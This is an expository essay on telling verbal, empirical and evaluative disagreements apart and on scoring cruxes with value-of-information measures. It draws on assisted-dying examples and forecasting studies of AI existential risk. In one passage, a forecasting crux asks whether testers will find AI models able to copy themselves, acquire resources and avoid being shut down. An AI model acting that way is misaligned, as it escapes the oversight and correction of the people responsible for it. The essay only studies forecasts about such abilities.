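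The same sentence can cause a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a real one between another pair, who might disagree about whether an animal was a squirrel or a mouse. A debater therefore has to classify disputes between particular people rather than sentences in the abstract.

Chalmers proposes the method of elimination for testing whether a dispute is verbal. It doesn't require the parties to define their terms, which people often can't do even for words they use perfectly well. The parties stop using the contested word and look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about that sentence instead. Otherwise, it was probably wholly verbal. For example, two people who disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word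 and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim, but if they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they may find nothing left to dispute without the word "planet".

Chalmers counts the new sentence as "part of the original dispute" roughly when reasonable parties who agreed that it was true would also agree that the original was true, and likewise if they agreed that it was false. This is very close to Sabien's definition of a double crux. Chalmers adds that the connection must not depend on the meaning of the contested word. Two people might disagree about whether Pluto is a planet only because they disagree about who is president of the astronomical society, whom both trust to decide what "planet" means. They could end their dispute by finding out who the president is, but they would learn nothing about Pluto.

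Ana and Ben are using the word "pressure" differently. Ana has in mind a daughter who keeps telling her father how much his care costs. Ben is also thinking of a father who asks to die because he can see what the cost is doing to his daughter, though she has never mentioned it. They drop the word, along with near-synonyms such as "coercion". Chalmers suggests replacing a contested word with numbered versions, so they might write pressure₁ for urging by someone else and pressure₂ for a patient's own wish to spare the family.

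Ana and Ben may both expect legalisation to add few requests under pressure₁ and many under pressure₂. If so, their dispute about whether it increases pressured requests was verbal, because they expected the same things to happen and described them differently. But if Ben also expects many more relatives to urge patients to ask, and Ana does not, they have an empirical dispute. If they now use "pressure" only for urging by other people, Ana's credence of 0.20 and Ben's of 0.70 concern the same claim. They also need to make "materially" precise, perhaps by replacing it with a figure such as one request in twenty.

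They may also discover an evaluative disagreement. Ana thinks the father's wish to spare his daughter is a reason of his own, and that the law should respect it like any other. Ben thinks nobody should be helped to die for that reason. They agree about what the father is thinking and no longer disagree about what to call it, but they still disagree about whether the law should let him act on it.

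Elimination fails with the most basic moral words. If Ana and Ben try to argue about whether assisted dying should be legal without using "should", they will turn to "right", "justified" or "permissible". If they give up those words too, they cannot state their disagreement. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and accepts that it does not make a dispute verbal. If a language had only one moral word, "good", its speakers could not state their moral disagreements without it, but they would still disagree. He thinks such cases are rare in English and arise only for especially primitive concepts. Even if they are rare, a judge should not conclude that a moral dispute is verbal just because nobody can state it without moral words.

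Some verbal disputes also matter in practice. Chalmers's examples include disputes over what counts as a breach of contract and what counts as torture, since calling an act torture can change how a community regards it. If a law on assisted dying required doctors to certify that the patient was under no pressure, the meaning of "pressure" would determine who could have an assisted death, and Ana and Ben would have good reason to argue about it. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that if a dispute is merely verbal, it seems right to declare it over. A debater who wrongly persuades the judge that a dispute is merely verbal therefore ends an argument that should have continued, which may suit the losing side.

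Agreement can also be merely verbal. Ana and Ben could both endorse the principle that patients must be free from pressure but mean different things by it. A judge who did not ask what they meant would think they had found common ground.

### Sorting arguments with language models

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to sort disagreements of this kind in bulk. They wanted to know why some people are optimistic about AI and others fear that it will cause human extinction or mass unemployment. They analyzed 463 transcripts from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, nearly every episode up to April 2025. The interviews usually last two or three hours, which gives guests time to explain their reasoning.

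The researchers distinguished five types of premise. A factual premise describes the present or past, a forecast describes the future, a causal premise connects a cause with an effect, a definitional premise states what a term covers, and a moral premise evaluates something. For example, "Crime has increased by 5%" is factual, "More police patrols will reduce crime" is causal, and "Public safety matters more than privacy" is moral.

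Two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared their work and produced the final version. They first summarised what each guest had said about AI. They then divided each argument into a conclusion, its premises and the links between them, and added any unstated premises it needed. Finally, they paired every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one and looked for the root divergence, which is the earliest conflict between the two and does not depend on any other. Yann LeCun, who dismisses predictions of extinction, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks catastrophe likely, first diverged on whether people can control advanced AI through its design. The models labelled this conflict factual.

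Pairing each of 26 optimistic arguments about existential risk with each of 43 pessimistic ones gave 1,118 pairs, of which 1,072 contained a real disagreement. The table compares how often each type of premise was the root of the disagreement with how common that type was in the paired arguments.

| Type of premise | Share of root divergences | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37% | 28% |
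| Forecast | 27% | 15% |
| Factual | 19% | 38% |
| Definitional | 17% | 4% |
| Moral | 1% | 15% |

Moral premises were fairly common but were almost never the root of the disagreement. Definitions were the root in about one pair in six despite being rare, which suggests that checking for verbal disputes is worthwhile. On employment, where only 39 pairs disagreed, 59% of the roots were causal and none were moral.

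A revised version from September 2026 compares many more pairs and adds a debate about AI and human relationships. Evaluative premises now account for 11.1% of the roots on existential risk, about nine times the original figure but still a small minority. The employment debate now includes the question of whether freedom from work is a gain or a loss of identity and purpose, which the researchers describe as a difference in evaluation.

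Two people independently checked 200 of the arguments the models extracted. They found nothing invented, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. But nobody checked the labels on the disagreements this way. The evidence for those labels is that when the models identified the same conflict, they gave it the same label 83% to 87% of the time. Models can also give the same label because they share a mistake. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier study, by two of them and another colleague, in which language models identified the source of a conflict nearly as well as people did but attributed too many conflicts to causal beliefs. A similar bias here would help produce the results in the table.

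The method may also undercount moral disagreement. Speakers left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated, so the models had to supply them. For Yampolskiy, one premise they added was that the destruction of humanity is bad. A model filling such a gap will tend to choose something nobody would dispute, and two such premises will not conflict. Searching for the earliest conflict probably has a similar effect, because many arguments begin with facts and end by evaluating an outcome. If a pair disagree about both, the factual conflict is likely to come first. The method might well classify Ana and Ben's dispute as causal because they disagree about pressured requests, even though settling that question would leave them divided about the law.

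Hardly anyone on either side of the AI debate thinks human extinction would be good, whereas people on opposite sides of the assisted dying debate often openly hold different values. The low share of moral roots in the AI debate therefore gives little idea of what the same method would find in debates about ethics.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Many moral words do not fit neatly into either group. "Good" and "wrong" evaluate an act but barely describe it, while "kind", "cowardly" and "cruel" do both. Bernard Williams called such concepts "thick" in 1985 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thick Ethical Concepts*). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016), he held that they guide action, because they typically indicate a reason to do something, and are also guided by the world, because whether they apply depends on how things are. Someone who calls a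 law cruel has given a reason to repeal it, but they cannot correctly use the word for a law just because they dislike it.

A debater might try to split the claim that a law is cruel into a description, that it causes suffering, and an evaluation, that this is bad. Hilary Putnam and John McDowell doubted that this is always possible. Surgeons cause suffering without being cruel, and a cruel remark may cause none if the victim doesn't understand it. On their view, someone who didn't share the outlook behind the word "cruel" couldn't tell which new cases it applied to, so no neutral description could replace it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question whether the evaluation is part of what such words mean.

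A debater needs to describe only the case in dispute, not every possible case of cruelty. Suppose Ana says that the present ban is cruel to a man with a painful, incurable illness, and Ben denies it. If they drop the word "cruel", they may agree that the man is suffering, that the ban prolongs his suffering and that nobody intends it to. Their remaining disagreement, about whether it is wrong to prolong one person's suffering to protect others, is evaluative. Ana may reply that this leaves out something she meant by "cruel". If nobody can put the missing part into other words, the debater should label her claim as both descriptive and evaluative.

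"Pressure" is a mild example of a thick word. Calling a request pressured describes how it came about and also suggests that something is wrong with it. This is why Ana and Ben found an evaluative disagreement when they stopped using the word.

### When beliefs about facts follow values

The shared-facts test requires people to imagine different facts while keeping their values the same. This is difficult if their values have influenced their factual beliefs. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, asked people about invented dilemmas and about real ones such as capital punishment. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*, the materials ranged from versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one, to evidence on stem-cell research. The more immoral people thought an act was in itself, the less good they expected it to do.

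Someone who thinks execution is both wrong in itself and useless faces no dilemma. In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto argue that people often deny moral complexity in this way, and that groups with different values therefore come to hold different factual beliefs. Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* reports that the tendency was stronger in people who had strong moral convictions and thought themselves well informed. Recruiting knowledgeable judges may therefore not avoid the problem.

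A correlation like this could also arise if people came to think execution wrong because they believed it did no good. *Motivated Political Reasoning*, by Barron, Becker and Huck, tested the direction of influence in a preregistered online experiment with 1,500 Americans. Moral values affected beliefs about facts, and the effect depended on people's political leanings. Participants did not distort their beliefs when they had a financial incentive to do so.

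*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things that the evidence did not support, such as that a friend accused of a crime is innocent.

Ben may believe that legalisation increases pressured requests partly because he already opposes legalisation. The claim would still be empirical, because evidence could settle it whatever Ben's reasons for believing it. But it would not be much of a crux for him, because if the evidence went against it he might find another factual objection. A debater who described the dispute as empirical would classify the claim correctly but miss that Ben's opposition doesn't depend much on it.

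The shared-facts test can sometimes reveal this. If Ben supposes that legalisation does not increase pressured requests and still opposes it as firmly, his opposition did not depend on that claim. But someone whose values shape his beliefs may also be wrong about how he would respond to different facts. Showing him real evidence and then asking about the law again would be a better check, although it takes longer and requires that such evidence exist. The judge should be monitored too, since a judge who opposes assisted dying may be too easily convinced that legalisation leads to pressure.

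### Disagreements without common ground

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (2005, first published in 1985), Robert Fogelin doubts that argument can help at all with some moral disputes. He thinks arguments work because people share many beliefs and preferences, along with procedures for settling disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit last year can look it up, because both trust the record book. A deep disagreement is a conflict between framework propositions, Fogelin's term for the basic commitments on which arguing depends. Both sides may be unbiased, consistent and precise and still disagree. Fogelin concludes that the conditions for argument do not exist in such cases.

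Fogelin's first example is abortion. People on opposite sides can agree about when the fetus develops a heartbeat, when brain waves appear, when it could survive outside the womb, and even that human life is sacred, yet still disagree about the moral status of the fetus. A debater rewarded for clarifying the dispute would bring the underlying principles into the open so that both sides could discuss them. Fogelin considers this remedy and expects it to fail. Someone who believes that an immortal soul enters the fertilised egg holds this belief as part of a religious tradition whose many beliefs and practices support one another, so there is no isolated premise to examine.

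The belief about the soul is also hard to sort. No observation could settle it, it makes no claim about what is good or more important, and believers and atheists may mean the same thing by "soul". Truong and colleagues found a similar problem in the AI debate, where they thought evidence could do little to settle what consciousness requires. The shared-facts test can still be used if the sheet can include such claims. Opponents in the abortion debate could suppose that the fetus has a soul, then that it does not, and find that they agree about abortion in each case. Their disagreement would then be metaphysical, and a debater without a label for it would probably report it as a difference in values.

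Several philosophers have argued that Fogelin was too pessimistic. Dana Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, replies that people need to share procedures and skills to argue, not beliefs about the topic, although the procedures become harder to maintain as their beliefs diverge. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, describes Richard Feldman's reply that framework propositions cause no unusual difficulty for rational argument. Fogelin did not claim that deep disagreements are common, and warned that a heated disagreement need not be a deep one.

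A judge can understand a disagreement that the parties cannot resolve. Fogelin's discussion of racial quotas in affirmative action is an example. Opponents object that some people who benefit from quotas have never suffered from prejudice, and that some who are disadvantaged by quotas have never gained from it. Defenders can accept this and reply that the prejudice was directed at people as members of a group. The dispute therefore seems to depend on whether fairness is owed to individuals or to groups. Someone who reads Fogelin's account understands the dispute better, although neither side has given way.

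Fogelin's argument is mainly a reason not to reduce a moral outlook to a single principle. If someone's view of abortion depends on a whole religious tradition, a debater who says only that this person values life more than choice leaves out most of what the judge needs to know.

### If evaluative claims can be true or false

Moral realists hold that some evaluative claims are true whatever anyone's attitude towards them. In their view, Ana and Ben's remaining evaluative disagreement is a disagreement in belief, and at least one of them is mistaken. Stevenson, by contrast, thought that moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes, and that some moral disputes may have no rational resolution. A debater who followed Stevenson without saying so might present the remaining disagreement as a difference in taste, and the judge might conclude that there was nothing left to discuss.

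One can use Stevenson's distinction without accepting his theory. A moral realist can agree that observation alone does not settle whether the state may help to end a life that could last for decades, just as it does not settle whether there are infinitely many primes. Stevenson also allowed that people who agreed on the facts could still change one another's attitudes through open-minded discussion.

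Ana might ask Ben whether a patient who could live for decades on a ventilator should be allowed to refuse it. If Ben says yes, he accepts that such a patient may choose to die, and he has to explain why the state may permit that choice but not help with it. He might answer that helping someone to die is morally different from letting them die, which is another evaluative claim. If Ana persuaded him that this claim was false, he might change his mind about the law without learning any new facts about assisted dying.

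## Measuring how informative a crux is

Ana's credence in U would be 0.40 if she learned that C (the claim about pressured requests) is true and 0.90 if she learned that it is false. The difference between these credences does not depend on how likely she thinks C is. Suppose someone alleges that a country with such a law has concealed the killing of thousands of patients who never asked to die. Ana's credence in U would fall from 0.80 to 0.05 if she learned that this was true, and rise to 0.81 if false. The difference of 0.76, compared with 0.50 for C, would make the allegation the better crux. But Ana gives it a 1% chance of being true, so she expects an investigation to find it false, which would raise her credence in U by only 0.01.

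Value of information (VOI) takes these chances into account. It measures how much someone expects the answer to a crux to reduce their uncertainty about U.

### Uncertainty before and after

Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question on which someone has credence x, it is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. It is 1 bit at a credence of 0.5 and falls to 0 as the credence approaches 0 or 1. Ana's credence of 0.80 in U gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. Ben is less sure, and his credence of 0.30 gives an entropy of 0.88 bits.

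Let p be someone's credence in U now, q their credence in the crux, and p1 and p0 the credences in U they would have if the crux turned out to be true or false. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define VOI as

VOI = H(p) − [q H(p1) + (1 − q) H(p0)].

The part in square brackets is the uncertainty the person expects to have after learning the answer. For C, in bits:

| | Uncertainty now | If C is true | If C is false | Expected after learning the answer | VOI |
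|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.722 | 0.971 | 0.469 | 0.2 × 0.971 + 0.8 × 0.469 = 0.569 | 0.15 |
| Ben | 0.881 | 0.610 | 0.934 | 0.7 × 0.610 + 0.3 × 0.934 = 0.707 | 0.17 |

The allegation about concealed killings is worth only 0.02 bits to Ana, because she is so confident that it is false.

No question can have a higher VOI than U itself, because answering U would remove all of a person's uncertainty. The maximum VOI is therefore H(p), and researchers often report VOI as a percentage of it. For Ana, C's VOI is 21% of her maximum, and for Ben it is 20% of his.

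These percentages can mislead when someone is nearly certain. Dora has three sufficient reasons for opposing legalisation, and her credence in U is only 0.008. C is worth 0.019 bits to her, about an eighth of what it is worth to Ana. But Dora has only 0.067 bits of uncertainty, so C offers her 28% of her maximum. The percentage is therefore higher for Dora than for Ana, even though Dora would oppose legalisation whatever the answer.

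### Why VOI is also an expected change of belief

If C turned out to be true, Ana would be more uncertain than she is now, because 0.40 is closer to an even chance than 0.80. Her entropy would rise by a quarter of a bit. It seems strange to count this as a loss of information when she has just learned something that made her change sides.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far a belief has moved instead of how certain it has become. If someone's credence changes from p to p′, the divergence of the new credence from the old is

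KL(p′‖p) = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

It is zero if the credence stays the same and positive otherwise. For Ana, it is 0.551 bits if C is true and 0.053 bits if C is false. She gives C a 20% chance of being true, so her VOI is the weighted average 0.2 × 0.551 + 0.8 × 0.053, or 0.153 bits.

The two calculations always agree for someone whose credences are consistent. Expanding the logarithms shows that the divergence is the sum of two terms, −H(p′) and −p′ log₂ p − (1 − p′) log₂(1 − p). The possible values of p′ must average to p, since someone who expected to become more confident on learning the answer should already be more confident. For Ana, 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.90 is 0.80, her present credence. The second term therefore averages to H(p), and the expected divergence is H(p) minus the average of H(p′), which is the definition of VOI.

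People's stated credences often don't meet this condition. The two calculations then give different results, and the entropy version can give a negative VOI. When the Forecasting Research Institute used VOI to study a dispute about AI, it asked people for p, q and p1 and calculated p0 from them. This guarantees consistency, but it hides any inconsistency that asking for p0 would have revealed.

KL divergence can also be understood through the logarithmic score, which rates a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. As *Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions* (2018) explains, the divergence of one forecast from another is how much better someone who believes the first expects to score than someone who states the second. VOI is therefore how much a person expects their score to improve from learning the answer to the crux.

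Ana's VOI depends only on her own credences, so it can be calculated even though nobody will ever score her forecast of whether assisted dying should be legal. This makes VOI attractive for questions without answers we can check against, but it also means that VOI doesn't measure whether her new opinion would be better than her old one.

### Other ways to rank questions

VOI is only one measure of a question's usefulness, and other measures can rank the same questions differently. Dai and colleagues make this point, citing Nelson's *Finding useful questions* (2005) and Frankel and Kamenica's *Quantifying information and uncertainty* (2019).

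One family of measures uses likelihood ratios, which describe how strongly an answer would count for or against U. If the alleged killings had happened, Ana's odds on U would fall by a factor of 76, compared with a factor of 6 if C were true. Ranking cruxes by the strongest possible evidence would therefore put the allegation far ahead of C, while VOI puts it far behind. Rosenberg and colleagues considered this choice in their 2025 *Risk Analysis* article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. According to Dai and colleagues, they preferred VOI because it reflects both the size of a change in belief and its probability, whereas likelihood ratios ignore the probability of the crux.

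Another measure, impact, is the average absolute change in credence. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 has the same impact as one from 0.89 to 0.99, but the KL divergence is four times as large for the second rise because it nearly eliminates the remaining doubt. A question that might make someone almost certain can therefore rank higher on VOI than on impact.

The institute's report on the same project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives another reason for choosing a logarithmic measure. Many participants had credences near zero, and the researchers thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. KL divergence only partly reflects this judgement, since it is 0.0006 bits for the first rise and 0.005 for the second. The first rise scores higher only if we divide each figure by the person's initial uncertainty, as in the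 percentage version of VOI.

### Measuring the gap between two people

VOI describes one person at a time, but a debater who wants to explain a disagreement needs to know how a crux affects the gap between two people's credences. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much learning the answer to the crux is expected to change that gap.

Ana and Ben may disagree about how learning whether C is true will affect their credences in U. Ana thinks C is probably false and expects Ben's credence to average 0.55 once they know. Ben thinks C is probably true and expects Ana's to average 0.55. On average, each expects the other's credence to change and their own to stay the same.

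Rosenberg and colleagues therefore combine the two people's credences in the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Ana's odds on C are 1 to 4, or 0.25, and Ben's are 7 to 3, or 2.33. The square root of their product is 0.76, which corresponds to a combined credence, c, of 0.43.

To measure the disagreement itself, the researchers add the KL divergences in both directions. If a and b are the two people's credences in U, the disagreement is

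D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a).

This is the score Ana would gain by adopting Ben's credence if Ben were right, plus the score Ben would gain by adopting Ana's if she were right. VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected once the crux is settled:

VOD = D(now) − [c D(if the crux is true) + (1 − c) D(if it is false)].

A crux is convergent if the two people are expected to disagree less once they know the answer (positive VOD), and divergent if they are expected to disagree more (negative VOD).

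Ana and Ben's disagreement is now 1.61 bits. It would be 0.48 bits if C were true and 0.57 bits if C were false. The expected value is therefore 0.53 bits, which makes the VOD of C 1.08 bits. Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms to base 10, which would make all these numbers about 70% smaller without changing their ratios.

The plain gap between their credences is easier to interpret. It falls from 0.50 to 0.25 either way, so half of it remains. On the logarithmic scale, only a third of the disagreement remains, because that measure grows faster than the gap.

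Settling an ideal convergent crux would leave almost no disagreement. In an example from the report, Alice gives a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and Bob gives 40%. Both would say 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030 and less than 1% if it did not. They disagree only about how likely that transformation is, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Settling this would remove over 99% of their disagreement. Alice and Bob have already achieved what Sabien wanted from a double crux, since they accept nearly the same if-then statements.

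### What the remaining half consists of

The calculation separates the part of Ana and Ben's disagreement that depends on C from everything else. It doesn't show that half of their disagreement is about facts and the other half is about values. Ana and Ben also disagree about D, the claim that most wishes to die would fade after a year of good care. Ana gives D a credence of 0.25 and Ben gives it 0.60. Some of the 0.25 of disagreement that remains after C is settled may come from D, or from other disagreements that nobody has mentioned.

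The remaining gap is evaluative residue only if it survives the shared-facts test. A debater would first have to ask for their credences in U if C and D are both false, because these cannot be worked out from the figures for C alone and D alone. The debater also cannot simply add the VOI of C to the VOI of D to get the VOI of settling both, because settling one may change how much there is to learn from the other. Ana's credences are consistent only if she thinks C and D are more likely to be true together than they would be if they were independent. This is plausible because a wish that comes from pressure may well fade when the pressure does.

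### Informative cruxes that leave the gap alone

Let E be the claim that doctors can reliably tell which illnesses will remain incurable. Ana and Ben both give E a credence of 0.50. Learning that E is true would make both more favourable to legalisation, raising Ana's credence in U to 0.95 and Ben's to 0.45. Learning that E is false would lower Ana's to 0.65 and Ben's to 0.15. They would both learn a good deal, but the gap between their credences in U would be 0.50 either way.

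| | VOI for Ana (bits) | VOI for Ben (bits) | Gap if true | Gap if false | Expected gap | VOD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (pressured requests) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.08 |
| D (wishes that fade) | 0.17 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.41 | −0.03 |
| E (reliable prognosis) | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.37 |

The VOD of E is negative even though the plain gap does not change, because the logarithmic scale gives more weight to differences near 0 and 1. On this scale, the difference between 0.95 and 0.45 is larger than the difference between 0.80 and 0.30.

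E could not have been a convergent crux, whatever numbers Ana and Ben had given for its effect on U, because they give E the same credence. They therefore weight its possible answers in the same way. Across those answers, Ana's credence in U must average 0.80 and Ben's 0.30, so the expected gap cannot be less than 0.50. This is also true on the logarithmic scale. Settling a crux can be expected to bring two people closer only if they disagree about the crux, which is the first of Sabien's three conditions for a double crux.

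D would be the best of the three for a debater interested only in Ana's VOI, although it provides almost no information about Ben. D also shows how much the choice of scale can matter. The expected gap falls from 0.50 to 0.41, but the VOD is very slightly negative because Ana's credence would be 0.92 if D were false, and the logarithmic measure counts that outcome as a severe disagreement.

If clarifying a dispute means explaining why two people disagree, VOD comes closer to measuring that than VOI does. E accounts for some of Ana's uncertainty and some of Ben's but none of the difference between their views, so a judge who heard only about E would still not know why they disagree. C has a high VOD because Ana and Ben disagree about it and both their views depend on it.

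But a crux can be helpful even if its VOD is negative. Suppose Ana and Ben learned that many people with incurable illnesses would use the law. Ana might take this as evidence of how badly they need it, and Ben as evidence that many would feel they ought to use it. Ana and Ben would then disagree more, but the judge would have learned that they interpret the same fact in opposite ways. A debater rewarded in proportion to VOD would avoid raising such a fact.

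Researchers who have worked with their opponents report a similar difference between understanding and agreement. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents in a dispute design a study together and agree beforehand what evidence should shift each side's views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether anyone had changed their mind. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the study classed as complicated. Some in the last group said they now knew when each side's theory held. VOD would miss this kind of progress if everyone's confidence in their own theory stayed the same.

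A reward has to be a single number, but neither number can replace the credences it is calculated from. A judge who knows that Ana would move to 0.40 or 0.90 and Ben to 0.15 or 0.65, depending on whether C is true, and how likely each thinks C is, can see who would change sides and why. The judge could not work this out from the VOD of 1.08 bits alone.

### Eight weeks of trying to find cruxes

Rosenberg and colleagues ran the largest test of these measures, an adversarial collaboration, in April and May 2023. U was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. They recruited 11 people who thought this very unlikely and 11 who were seriously worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The worried participants were specialists in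 AI and its risks.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing threats to humanity. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. One possible explanation was that the participants had not engaged with each other's arguments for long enough to understand them.

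The new project gave them more help. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. They and the researchers produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, almost all of which would be settled by 2030. The researchers turned the best ones into forecasting questions and asked everyone how likely each event was and what they would think about U if it happened.

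At the end, the participants listed the three best arguments for each side. The sceptics' account of the worried group's case closely resembled the worried group's own, and vice versa. Both groups could explain, for example, that sceptics doubted theoretical arguments and thought it would be very hard to kill every human. This is fairly good evidence of understanding, but the researchers did the comparison themselves and did not ask the participants whether their opponents had represented them accurately. Some participants complained, unprompted, that the other side had misunderstood them.

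The groups hardly converged. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

One of the best convergent cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Across all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one worried participant, the median pair expected the answer to remove only 5.35% of their disagreement.

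In that pair, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, Blake gave a catastrophe a 0.2% chance and Yael gave it 22.9%, so they began 22.7 percentage points apart. If testers found the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If testers did not find them, Yael's would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. The pair's combined credence in the crux was 22%, so the outcome where testers did not find them carried more weight. The 5.35% comes from the logarithmic scale, and Rosenberg and colleagues translate it into a drop from 22.7 points to 21.5. A weighted average of the two gaps gives 21.7, also a reduction of about 5%.

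Blake and Yael would therefore not end up halfway between their current views. The crux is convergent mainly because Yael would worry somewhat less if several years passed without the dangerous abilities appearing.

Arithmetic limits how far a single question can move a sceptic. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently believe they have more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise this to 1%. The researchers never asked what people would think if several of the events happened together, so the report cannot show how much of the gap a combination of cruxes would close.

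The dispute was about whether an event will happen, which is an empirical question. Settling the best crux would still have left the median pair with about 95% of their disagreement, and none of what remained was a difference in values. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of it to broader assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and gave little weight to arguments with many theoretical steps, while the worried group thought about what had happened to other species when humans arrived. If so much disagreement can remain on a question of fact, a debater has no good reason to assume that whatever Ana and Ben still disagree about after C is settled must be a difference in values.

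The researchers learned more about the disagreement when they changed the ultimate question. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045. Much of the dispute therefore seems to have been about how soon AI would become dangerous and whether it would kill everyone. A search limited to events before 2030 was unlikely to reveal this.

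### High scores without explanations

Some of the questions that scored highest on VOI did little to explain the dispute. Among the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for the worried group was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. For the sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would raise their estimates to at least 5%. Each group would be most influenced by a change of mind among people like themselves.

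This is reasonable, because experts who change their minds have probably learned something. But the answer would not show what they had learned, just as Ana could not learn from the doctors' regret where she had gone wrong. VOI measures how strongly a crux is connected with someone's view of U, and the connection need not involve their reasons for that view. Most participants seem to have interpreted the questions this broadly. For instance, they might have treated new regulation as a sign that AI had become alarming, even if they thought the regulation itself would reduce the risk.

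The question about safety researchers also shows how much VOI and VOD can differ. For the median worried participant, its VOI was 2.4% of their maximum, higher than for any other question with a 2030 deadline, but it was also the most divergent question in the study. The median pair on this question were Riley, who gave a catastrophe a 30% chance, and Claire, who thought it practically impossible. Riley's estimate would fall to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to about 34% if they did not, while Claire's would stay the same either way. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would change their minds and Claire thought there was a 1% chance, so their combined credence was about 5%, and the expected gap between them grew from 30 points to about 33.

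Whether the world economy would grow by at least 15% in a single year by 2070 was an even more informative question for the worried group. It was worth 8.9% of their maximum VOI and was also divergent. Several topics common in arguments about AI risk, including whether average US growth would reach 4% by 2030, had no value for the median member of either group.

These rankings are uncertain because there were only 11 people on each side. The researchers resampled the participants to test how much the rankings depended on who took part. The top questions for the worried group mostly kept their places. Among the sceptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above any given rival about three-quarters of the time, but much of the lower ranking was noise.

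### Interviewing people for better questions

Most of the cruxes in the adversarial collaboration scored poorly, perhaps because people rarely set out to find informative questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a more deliberate method in *Conditional Trees* (2024). They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change this estimate. Further events could depend on earlier ones, forming a branching diagram called a conditional tree. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

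They compared 13 of these questions with the 10 questions about AI that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Eight forecasters, seven of them officially designated superforecasters, estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view of the risk of extinction. Nine of the 13 interview questions had a higher VOI than every platform question. The highest-scoring interview question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. Its VOI averaged 6.3% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

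Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. If the two kinds of question were equally informative, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in forty (p = .025). For questions with deadlines between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven to one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

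The platforms' questions were easy to beat, because users often choose questions that are interesting in themselves and nobody had selected these for their bearing on extinction. A stronger test would compare the interviews with another deliberate attempt to find cruxes, such as asking the same experts for a list without the branching structure. The interviews also took a lot of work, and eight forecasters is a small panel. Still, the experts who suggested most of the questions were highly concerned about AI, while the forecasters who rated them were relatively sceptical. The interviews therefore produced questions that mattered to people who did not share the interviewees' views, as a debater addressing a divided audience would need to do.

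Both studies based their scores on what people said they would think if something happened. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking these answers as the questions begin to resolve in 2030, since people may not respond to the real event as they predicted. Scoring cruxes by movements in prediction markets avoids this problem but requires a market on U.

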